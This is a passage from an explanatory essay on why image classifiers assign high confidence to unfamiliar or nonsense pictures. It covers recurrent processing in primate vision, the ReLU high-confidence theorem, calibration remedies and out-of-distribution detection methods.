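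They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. For every ten-millisecond window, they trained a simple program to identify the object from the recorded activity, and noted when the program became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time to reach that accuracy was 115 milliseconds after the picture appeared for control pictures and 145 milliseconds for challenge pictures.

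The neurons began responding to both kinds of picture at the same time, so signals arriving late from the eye can't explain the extra 30 milliseconds. The researchers attribute the delay to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back within an area or return from later areas to earlier ones. Consistent with this, AlexNet's features predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the neurons' early responses but less than 20% in the later ones, when the answers to many of the challenge pictures emerged.

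In another test, a scrambled pattern appeared immediately after the picture. Earlier work suggests that such a pattern disrupts recurrent signals. With short viewing times, the pattern harmed the monkeys' performance more on challenge pictures than on control pictures. When the picture stayed up for 267 milliseconds, the difference disappeared.

Kar and colleagues didn't switch off any return connections, so their evidence for recurrence is indirect, and they call for experiments that switch them off. They also can't say whether the recurrent signals return to earlier visual areas, come from the front of the brain or stay within the inferior temporal cortex.

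Studies with other methods support the same conclusion. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that when people saw pictures more briefly, category information appeared later in their brain activity, as if the brain needed extra processing to make up for a poor first pass. *Beyond core object recognition* argues that people recognise partly hidden objects through recurrent processing, while a single feed-forward pass is largely enough for easier cases. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feed-forward connection in the brain's visual recognition pathway has at least one other connection running parallel to it, and recurrence matters most in unusual or ambiguous scenes.

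These results support Tsotsos's claim that human vision doesn't run in only one direction, but they are weaker evidence for the double take. The monkeys never got a second look, because each picture vanished after a tenth of a second. A similar delay, about 28 milliseconds, appeared when they watched the pictures with no task, so the extra processing seems to start automatically. This is a slight problem for selective tuning, in which the task triggers the return pass. Kar and colleagues also measured whether the monkeys chose correctly, not whether they felt confused.

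Some of the later activity might signal that the first interpretation doesn't fit. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* finds that responses along the pathway are consistent with error signals. An error signal could cause a controller to try again, or it could just adjust the interpretation locally, without the animal registering that anything was wrong.

The contrast between brains and machines is less clear with deeper feed-forward networks. Kar and colleagues tested AlexNet, which has eight layers, and also networks with more than 20, such as ResNet-50. The deeper networks left roughly 80 to 120 pictures in the challenge group, compared with 266 for AlexNet, and predicted the late neural responses somewhat better.

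There is a mathematical reason to expect this. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps does the same calculation as a deeper feed-forward network that reuses its weights from layer to layer, so extra layers can do some of what return connections do. They don't seem to do all of it, since the pictures that the deeper networks still got wrong took the monkeys' brains even longer to process.

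### The case for machine metacognition

Some psychologists and neuroscientists argue more generally that machines need metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. They base their argument on evidence that people do this with processes at least partly separate from those that make the original judgement.

In the BrainFacts interview *Brain, Think on Thyself*, Stephen Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London, describes several stages in how the brain tracks confidence. When someone judges the tilt of a line, conflict among the neurons that respond to different tilts affects her confidence. Areas in the prefrontal cortex also track confidence, and their tracking isn't tied to one kind of input. They continue to track it after she has decided, using information that wasn't available earlier. This tracking seems to happen without effort or instruction. When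 she reports her confidence or uses it to control what she does, regions at the very front of the brain also become active.

This partly answers a doubt about the moving-dots experiment, where a volunteer's confidence might simply reflect the same evidence as her choice. If Fleming is right, part of her confidence does, but later processes can revise it. But the experiments he describes also use closed questions, so like the dot experiment they only test how people monitor ordinary errors.

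In Harvard Gazette's *It's not easy being your brain* (2022), Fleming also says that robots tend to be overconfident in new situations and that nobody would want this in a self-driving car. He made this remark briefly at a public event and gave no data. However, his earlier *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014) describes how Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, calculated a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer. It could do this faster than its opponents. Watson answered questions in text, so it is not evidence about machine vision, but it shows that a machine can have a useful confidence signal and act on it.

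In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest general case for this view. They distinguish strategies for solving a problem from metacognitive strategies, which manage the problem-solving ones. People use metacognitive strategies to seek missing information, choose between methods that give conflicting advice and check whether a result is plausible. In one example, a leading cardiologist realises that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history and asks for his view. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that a system with these abilities would lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations and catch absurd results before acting on them.

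They doubt that ordinary training will teach a model to monitor its own reasoning. Training usually rewards the output, not the reasoning behind it, so a model can learn to give answers that look wise without monitoring anything. One proposal is to add checkpoints where a model measures its own uncertainty and stops to reconsider if its confidence falls below a set level.

Johnson and colleagues accept that current systems have some metacognition. On easier maths problems, language models can assess whether a step leads in the right direction. But they often produce a made-up answer when the right response is "I don't know", and they are poor at assessing their own abilities or the strength of their evidence.

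The paper supports Tsotsos less than its title might suggest. It is mainly about messy practical and social problems, where values conflict or the possible outcomes are unknown. It even uses low-level vision as an example of something people do almost optimally without needing wisdom. This doesn't contradict Tsotsos, because recognising an elephant in a living room involves more than low-level vision. But the paper offers him only an analogy, and he would still need evidence that monitoring is what makes people better at odd scenes.

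### Other causes of the same errors

The elephant experiment can't provide that evidence, because the researchers tested no people. They say it is reasonable to expect a human to recognise an unfamiliar combination of objects, and cite older research which found that people recognise objects out of context but take longer. A second pass could explain the extra time, but so could other things, such as slower recognition when the surroundings give no clues.

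Rosenfeld told Quanta that a person would probably notice an elephant in the room. She surely would, but if she recognizes the elephant immediately, she has no confusion to detect. Nobody has shown that she first calls it a chair and then corrects herself. She may do better than the detector just because her initial recognition is better.

The paper's own discussion suggests several causes, none of which involves a failure to notice confusion:

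- **Hidden parts.** A pasted object can cover part of another one, and detectors have long struggled with partly hidden objects.
- **Unfamiliar edges.** Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves abrupt borders that ordinary photographs don't contain. Copying an object within one picture leaves them too, so that test doesn't rule this out.
- **Sensitivity to position.** Detectors summarise neighbouring signals to save computation, and as a result a small shift of an object can change the output a lot.
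- **Misleading context.** Detectors learn which things tend to occur together. One of them reported a person near a pasted keyboard.
- **Removal of overlapping boxes.** A detector first produces many boxes, then deletes those that overlap a higher-scoring one. If the elephant makes one box disappear, a box that it had been suppressing can survive and affect others in turn. The changes can spread to objects far from the elephant.
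- **Mixed features.** When a detector classifies the contents of a box, it also uses signals from the background and from outside the box, as in the case of the cat and the zebra.

The researchers suspect that mixed features are the root cause of most of the errors, and that the apparent effects of context and hidden parts are special cases. They end by proposing selective tuning as a way to reduce interference between signals, and they don't mention self-monitoring. The idea that networks fail because they can't tell when a scene is confusing appears in the Quanta article, which calls it "a good guess", but not in the paper.

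### No way back, no signal, no use

"Networks can't do a double take" combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that networks have no return pass, that they have no signal of confusion, and that they don't use such a signal.

The claim about the return pass is correct for the standard classifiers and detectors of 2018, which were designed without one. It is less clearly correct for artificial networks in general, because researchers have built some with return connections, such as the one in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*. In language models, as Johnson and colleagues explain, later layers don't feed back to earlier ones while the model produces a word, but each word becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore process the same question many times.

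Experiments can test whether networks have a signal of confusion, but the elephant experiment didn't. Softmax confidence provides such a signal to some degree on ordinary errors, since it tends to be lower when a classifier is wrong. It was nearly useless for some networks on pictures like the photosphere, though another signal inside those networks might have worked better.

The claim that networks don't use their confidence is true of a plain classifier, which outputs its top label whether its confidence is 99% or 9%. This is the easiest of the three gaps to close. An engineer can set a confidence cut-off below which the system gives no answer. Watson did something similar by buzzing only when it was confident enough, and a detector that reports only boxes with confidence scores above 0.5 is a crude version.

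A return pass alone would do little to help a network notice confusion. Suppose an engineer adds one to ResNet-50 and runs it whenever confidence is below 90%. The network labels the photosphere "jellyfish" with 99% confidence, so the second pass never runs. Running it on every picture might improve recognition, as the extra 30 milliseconds seem to do for monkeys, but it would no longer be a response to confusion. To work as Tsotsos describes, the network would need a signal, other than its softmax confidence, that differed between the photosphere and a real jellyfish.

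## The view that high confidence follows from how classifiers are built and trained

A softmax value compares the classes on a list with one another, and nothing in ordinary training makes it fall when a picture is unfamiliar. It may therefore be possible to explain the jellyfish error without assuming that the classifier lacks a human ability. These facts explain why confidence in a nonsense picture can be high, but not why it is so often near 100%. Researchers have found reasons for that in the shape of the function a network computes and in how the network is trained.

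### A class for every possible picture

Nguyen and colleagues proposed an early version of this view to explain their fooling images. Their networks were discriminative models, which estimate $p(y|x)$, the probability of class $y$ given picture $x$. Such a model learns boundaries between classes, and these boundaries divide the whole space of possible pictures, so every picture, even one of static or stripes, falls in some class's region.

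Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, so the region that the classifier labels "starfish" may be much larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image can be far from the region's boundaries and also far from every photograph of a starfish. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their fooling images are of this kind.

A generative model would also estimate $p(x)$, how likely the picture itself is, so a system could discount the label whenever $p(x)$ was low. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

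Their hypothesis explains why every nonsense picture gets a label, but it doesn't fully explain the confidence. A model could divide the whole space of possible pictures into classes and still give every class nearly the same probability, except for pictures close to its training data. Whether it does depends on the logits it produces for pictures far from that data.

### The theorem about ReLU networks

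Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the logits of a large family of networks can produce high confidence on inputs far from the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The family includes networks with convolutional and residual layers, such as ResNet-50.

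The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise affine. An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so with one input its graph is a straight line. A function is piecewise affine if its input space can be split into a finite number of flat-sided regions and the function is affine within each. For example, $\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)$ is flat up to 0, has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and has slope 2 above 1.

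A ReLU network has this form because each unit either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. Within a region where no unit switches between the two, the network computes only weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A finite number of units can produce only a finite number of regions.

Now take almost any picture $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a number $\alpha$. According to the theorem, the softmax value of one class gets as close to 1 as one likes if $\alpha$ is large enough. The proof goes roughly as follows:

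1. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves along a straight ray that starts at the origin, the point where every pixel value is 0.
2. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. A ray that has left a region therefore can't come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one that extends to infinity.
3. In that last region every logit is affine, so along the ray the logit of class $k$ has the form $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$, where $s_k$ is a slope and $a_k$ a constant.
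4. The class with the steepest slope eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead over each of them grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
5. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the confidence approaches 100%.

Without the constants, logits of 2, 1 and 0 at some point in the last region become 10, 5 and 0 five times as far out. The exponentials of the new logits are about 22,026, 148 and 1, so the confidence rises from 67% to 99.3%, although the picture has gained no new feature of the winning class.

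The theorem has two small exceptions: directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, and regions in which two classes' scores respond identically to every pixel. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine the second occurring in an ordinarily trained network unless its output is constant.

They also proved that another kind of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network, behaves in the opposite way. Each of its logits is a sum of bumps centred on the training pictures:

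$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert x - x_l \rVert$ is the distance from $x$ to training picture $x_l$, $\alpha_{kl}$ sets the height of each bump, and $\gamma$ sets the width. Far from all the training pictures, every bump is close to 0, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

An RBF network has no estimate of $p(x)$, no return pass and no self-monitoring, yet its confidence drops on inputs far from the training data. So neither the lack of a second look nor being discriminative can be enough to explain a model's overconfidence on such inputs. RBF networks aren't a ready solution for photographs, though, because they measure distance pixel by pixel, and a photograph of a terrier can be far from a copy of itself shifted slightly to the left.

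*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports the same contrast among models that choose between two classes. For out-of-distribution inputs, all the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities, while a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model without a fixed number of parameters, stayed near 50%.

### Training for low confidence on noise

If ordinary training doesn't teach a network to give low confidence on strange pictures, an obvious remedy is to add training that does. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with blurred noise and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. In a stricter version, they changed each noise image's pixel values by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, as they searched for the variant with the highest confidence. They then trained the network to give low confidence on that variant.

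The table shows average confidence for a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The lowest possible value is 10%.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
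| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The remedy did not reduce accuracy, since the error rate on test photographs stayed between 8.4% and 8.9%. Training on noise also lowered confidence in pictures of house numbers, which the network had not been trained on, but it made no real difference for classrooms or for the objects in CIFAR-100. Like the fooling class that Nguyen and colleagues added, it seems to teach a network to recognise certain kinds of strange image. The photosphere is a natural photograph, so it may well not be one of them.

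The theorem also applies to networks given the stricter training, because they are still ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasingly large factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after the stricter training. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it rose from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, but for one trained on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

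### Why training keeps rewarding larger logits

The theorem is about inputs far from the data, but networks can be overconfident on familiar pictures too. A likely cause is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single picture it is

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the softmax value of the correct class. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.007. The label is the same in all three cases. The loss never quite reaches 0, so training keeps widening the gaps after the network has the answer right.

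The loss function isn't obviously the cause of overconfidence. Averaged over all the pictures a network might be given, the loss is lowest when the softmax values match the true probabilities, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A network with 99.9% confidence in a wrong label has at most 0.1% left for the right one, which gives a loss of at least 6.9. But a large network can learn to label nearly all its training pictures correctly. Larger logits then lower the loss on nearly every training picture, and few mistakes remain to be penalized. The network does make mistakes on new pictures, and its logits are still large there.

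When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, its cross-entropy loss on test pictures rose late in training even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network was choosing the right label more often, but its probability estimates were getting worse.

Guo and colleagues also found that calibration error was higher in deeper or wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The weight decay result fits the explanation well because smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits. Networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the numbers inside a network, were also worse calibrated, though the researchers could not explain why. They do not claim that any of these changes causes miscalibration.

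Memorising the training data can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), some classifiers are overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. Logistic regression, a much simpler method than a deep network, is one of them. According to the same review, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* showed that a model's structure matters more than its size for calibration, and that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

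### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling removes most of the excess confidence on familiar kinds of picture. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, it cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

It is a little surprising that dividing by one number works so well. Guo and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction that could scale each class's logit differently, but the fitted scaling factors were nearly the same for every class. This is roughly what one would expect if training had inflated all the logits together, as in the cross-entropy argument.

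The correction fails far from the data because dividing the logits by a fixed temperature $T$ turns a gap of $\alpha(s_k - s_j)$ into $\alpha(s_k - s_j)/T$, which still grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows. If $T$ is 2, an input has to be about twice as far out to reach the same confidence.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trained a network to distinguish two easily confused classes from CIFAR-100. Correcting its confidence with temperature scaling lowered the average on real test pictures from 94.5% to 74.5%. On random noise multiplied by 100, the average was 100% both before and after, so the corrected network was still more confident about the noise than about the photographs.

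### Averaging over the last layer's weights

Kristiadi and colleagues' own remedy is a Bayesian method that averages the predictions of networks with different weights. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, although other values would fit the training pictures almost as well. Networks with these alternative weights make mostly the same predictions near the training data. Far from the data, a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in logits, so the predictions differ and averaging them lowers the confidence.

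Doing this for every weight is costly, so they tried it on the last layer alone. They placed a bell curve around the trained weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. This is known as a Laplace approximation, and it works on a network that someone has already trained. With two classes, the confidence is approximately $\sigma(|z|) = 1/(1+e^{-|z|})$, where

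$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v}}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit and $v$ is its variance, a measure of how much the alternatives disagree.

If an input moves $\delta$ times as far out, $m$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ and $v$ in proportion to $\delta^2$. The top and bottom of the fraction then grow at the same rate, so $z$ approaches a constant. For example, if $m = 2\delta$ and $v = 4\delta^2$, the ordinary confidence is 88% and the averaged confidence 78% at $\delta = 1$. At $\delta = 10$, the ordinary confidence is nearly 100%, while the averaged confidence is 83% and stays there however far out the input goes.

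The theorem in the paper limits the confidence far from the data to at most

$$\sigma\!\left( \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}}} \right)$$

where $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is the overall size of the last layer's trained weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the bell curve in its narrowest direction. If the curve is very narrow in even one direction, this limit is close to 100% and guarantees very little.

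The proof covers only two classes. For the pair of CIFAR-100 classes, average confidence on the noise fell from 100% to 53.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the digit network's fell only from 100% to 99.9%. The paper describes all the Bayesian methods as performing well far from the data, which overlooks this failure. Being "just a bit" Bayesian was not enough for the digit network, but a version that covered all the layers lowered its confidence to 55.6%.

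Noise was also a favourable test, because the researchers had used noise images to choose the width of the bell curve. Averaging did little to help the CIFAR-10 network tell unfamiliar photographs from real test pictures. It lowered average confidence in photographs of scenes from 74.5% to 57.4%, but it also lowered confidence in the test pictures, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The AUROC for telling the two apart rose only from 91.9% to 92.7%.

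Even where the method works, confidence far from the data settles at a constant that may be above an even split. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig's follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), attributes this to the variance growing only with the square of the distance. They added a random term equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units, which makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. In the example above, if $v$ were $4\delta^3$, the confidence at $\delta = 100$ would be 54% and would keep falling towards 50%. They prove that confidence approaches an even split for any number of classes.

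### Pixel values have a limit

A serious objection to using the ReLU theorem to explain fooling images is that the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, while pixel values are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1, every possible image lies inside a box, including the photosphere, the tumbling school bus and all the evolved patterns. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

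It is more relevant to inputs without a natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends it to cases where only some of the inputs grow, such as the time since a patient's scan. According to the paper, the limiting behaviour already appears a few years beyond the observed data.

There is no proof of high confidence inside the box, but there is experimental evidence. Hein and colleagues moved the values of their multiplied noise back into the allowed range, and their four ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. At a factor of 8.1, about seven in eight values would hit the maximum, so many of these images must have been nearly white with darker specks. When the researchers searched around noise images inside the box, they found variants on which each of the four networks had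 an average confidence of essentially 100%.

This is possible partly because an image has so many input values. Suppose that raising or lowering a single value by a tenth of its range widens one class's lead by only 0.0001. A picture for ResNet-50 has about 150,000 values, so changing each of them in the direction that favors that class widens the lead by 15. A lead of 11.5 is enough for 99% confidence among 1,000 classes. In a related study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy make this kind of argument. They attribute large regions of high confidence to models that are roughly linear over short distances and have very many inputs.

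The other reason is that fooling images often contain real evidence for their label, like the grid of buttons in the "remote control". A search for a high softmax value only has to find features that distinguish a class from the others on the list, and it can leave out the object's other usual features. Training also does little to make a network count an implausible number of buttons against the label, because the training photographs don't include implausible remote controls labeled as something else.

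This second explanation seems better for the patterned images and probably for the photosphere, which may share colours and textures with photographs of jellyfish. For static, which has no visible features, the sum of many tiny effects is more plausible. Neither explanation can be used to estimate how often an unfamiliar picture that nobody searched for will get high confidence.

Some evidence suggests that networks tend to become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs from eight datasets, including corrupted photographs and sketches of ImageNet objects. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal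 to its share of the training data, which is about 0.1% per class for ImageNet.

Kang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism and found that the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to the patterns that training pictures produce. Unfamiliar pictures match these patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, which produce something close to the blind guess.

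This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem. Hein and colleagues made inputs larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly made them stranger without making them much larger. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers only inputs of limited size. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and don't claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. The pattern is also only a tendency, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the noise experiment was less confident about noise than about real photographs, but its confidence on noise was still 82.5%, far above the 10% of a blind guess.

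Searches therefore seem almost always able to find confident nonsense, but it seems less typical of unfamiliar pictures in general. The evolutionary program searched for it directly, and the researchers who built ImageNet-O found it by filtering a large collection of pictures.

### Networks without plain ReLUs

Many newer networks, including vision transformers, use a smooth function called GELU in place of the ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem does not automatically extend to such functions. A single GELU unit grows in a straight line for large positive inputs and flattens to 0 for large negative ones, but the output of the GELU network they measured kept growing on both sides. Other GELU networks may behave differently.

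Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, makes more of a difference. It subtracts the average of a layer's numbers and divides the results by their spread, so multiplying all the numbers by 10 doesn't change the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks, a standard simplification in theory. It proves that without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit, while a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input.

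In tests of small ReLU networks with one input, the ordinary network's output continued in a straight line beyond the data. The output of networks with a normalisation layer soon levelled off, and the layer's position made little difference.

If the same were true of classifiers, step 4 of the ReLU proof would fail, because no class's lead could grow forever. But Ziomek and colleagues assume that training fits the outputs to fixed numerical targets. Cross-entropy sets no such target for a logit, since increasing the correct class's lead always lowers the loss further. The limit they prove also grows with the number of training examples, so it may be too high to matter in practice.

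Limiting the logits would not rule out fooling images, because a top logit that leads each of the others by 11.5 is enough for 99% confidence. Although ViT-B/16 has layer normalisation throughout, Gupta and colleagues found static that it labelled with a median confidence of 99.5%.

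## The view that networks hold the warning signal but do not report it

If a classifier gave a nonsense picture 99% confidence but always gave real photographs 99.9%, the error would do little harm, because a cut-off between the two would catch it. Some researchers accept that a network's confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that it is right, but argue that networks often respond differently to strange pictures and that a simple program can detect the difference. On this view, a machine can give a useful warning of uncertainty without a human-like ability to notice confusion.

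### Ranking with the softmax

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the original case in 2016. They used the largest softmax value as a score for ranking pictures, not as a probability. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 77%, which is absurd as a probability, but the score still separated noise from real test pictures with an AUROC of 97%. A classifier for 100 classes also averaged 77% on noise, higher than its average on real pictures it misread, and its AUROC for noise was still 88%.

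The signal was weaker when the foreign material resembled the training data. A program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%. For blog articles, which are closer to newspaper style, the AUROC was 61%.

### Reading more of the network

Subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves softmax confidence unchanged, so a detector might do better by using the largest logit directly. A related score, called energy, uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Both scores fall when all the logits fall together.

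Other detectors use the output of the network's second-to-last layer. This layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer computes the logits from them. A detector can store the features of the training pictures and measure how far a new picture's features are from them.

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a combination of bell curves to a classifier's features for the CIFAR-100 training pictures, to estimate how probable any set of features was. Test pictures that the classifier got wrong tended to have improbable features. A model of the raw pixels hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so the useful information was in the classifier's features.

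For ordinary mistakes, the feature score did as well as temperature-scaled confidence on one network and worse on another. Its advantage was in detecting adversarial examples, where scores based on logits were unreliable and it achieved an AUROC of 76% to 100%, depending on the network and the attack. But the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, and someone who knows about a detector can often find pictures that fool it too.

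### Paying for hints

All these detectors work on an already trained network. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) instead trained networks to produce a separate confidence score. They compare the method to an exam in which a student can ask for hints but loses a few marks for doing so. A sensible student asks for hints only on the questions she would probably get wrong, so the number of hints shows how unsure she was.

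1. The network gets a second output, $c$, between 0 and 1, which it computes from the same features as the label.
2. During training, the program mixes the network's answer with the correct one. If $p$ is the softmax value of the correct class, the mixed value is $p' = c\,p + (1-c)$. With $c = 1$ there is no hint, and with $c = 0$ the network gets the whole answer.
3. The loss includes a price for the hint:

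$$L = -\ln p' - \lambda \ln c$$

4. Training adjusts the weights to lower this total, so it favours a low $c$ only where the hint is worth the price.
5. After training there are no more hints, and $c$ serves as the confidence score.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the network gives the correct class a probability $p$ of only 10%. Without a hint, the loss is 2.30. A hint with $c = 0.37$ raises the mixed probability to 67% and lowers the loss to 0.90, including the penalty for the hint. If $p$ is already 90%, the same hint raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.53. At this value of $\lambda$, a hint lowers the loss only if $p$ is below about 67%.

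However, the network has to compute $c$ from the picture alone, without the correct label, so training pushes it to predict which pictures it is likely to misclassify. This makes $c$ closer to a second-order judgement than softmax confidence is, because the network learns $c$ as an estimate of its own success.

The method needed three adjustments. First, $c$ often drifted to 1 for every picture, so the researchers kept changing the weight on the penalty for hints to hold the average penalty near a fixed target. Second, networks could rely on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, so the researchers offered hints only half the time. Third, a large network can learn to label every training picture correctly, which leaves it no mistakes to learn doubt from. The researchers cropped, flipped and partly masked the pictures to make them hard enough that the network still made some mistakes.

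To test the scores, DeVries and Taylor set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, then counted how many foreign pictures also passed. A VGG13 network trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly accepted 42% of the foreign pictures with softmax confidence and 19% with learned confidence. For a DenseNet, the share fell from 41% to 29%. Accuracy on familiar pictures hardly changed, and the networks had seen no foreign pictures in training.

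### Disagreement between networks

Engineers can also detect uncertainty by comparing several networks. In a deep ensemble, they train copies of a network from different random starting values and average their softmax values. Comparing the copies can separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single network mixes.

Suppose two networks both give a blurred terrier 50% for "Norwich terrier" and 50% for "Norfolk terrier". Both predictions mark the picture as ambiguous, and their average is the same even split. Now suppose one network gives a strange picture 100% for "jellyfish" and the other gives it 100% for "jigsaw puzzle". The average is again an even split, but each network is fully confident in a different label.

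Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out the standard way to express the difference. It uses entropy, $H$, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{disagreement}$$

An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The equation is therefore 1 = 1 + 0 for the terrier and 1 = 0 + 1 for the strange picture.

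The fooling images give this idea some support. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns to fool one network, and its twin often disagreed with it about them. But disagreement is a weaker defence against someone who can search for images on which the whole ensemble agrees, as Nguyen's team did with three networks.

Li and colleagues also object that disagreement measures how much the training data leaves undecided. With unlimited training data, the networks would all agree, and no picture would count as foreign. They illustrate this with a method that is similar to an ensemble but needs less computation, and keeps a range of possible weights for the last layer only. As they added training pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, this method became worse at detecting foreign pictures, until it did little better than a single network.

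This objection seems too strong for full ensembles. More photographs of dogs don't determine how a network should treat television static, so networks with different inner layers could classify every dog the same way and still classify static differently. The experiment can't test this, because all its variants shared the same inner layers.

### Training on outliers

When Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise, the networks learned to give it low confidence, but their confidence on photographs of things outside their classes fell little. Outlier exposure, another method from 2018, trains on real photographs of such things instead. It adds a term to the loss that is lowest when the network gives every class equal probability for these photographs.

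Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detection methods, including outlier exposure, under the same conditions. For a CIFAR-100 network, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC on pictures of other everyday objects from 80% to 88%. That average combines very different results on two collections. According to *AOE* (2026), the AUROC was 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.7% on CIFAR-10.

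This is probably because the training outliers also came from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues had removed every class that appeared in the test, so the network hadn't seen those objects. But it could still have learned what shrunken ImageNet photographs look like, much as Nguyen and colleagues' retrained network learned to spot a style of computer-generated image.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and an extra "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues also report that outlier exposure cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. So teaching a network to doubt unusual pictures can make it worse at recognising a dog in an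 unusual style.

### Near and far

OpenOOD divides pictures from outside a network's training classes into "near" ones, which resemble those classes, and "far" ones, which don't. For a CIFAR-10 network, other objects are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far. ImageNet's classes are too varied for such a division, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test collections by how well existing detectors did on them. This sorting itself produces some of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet.

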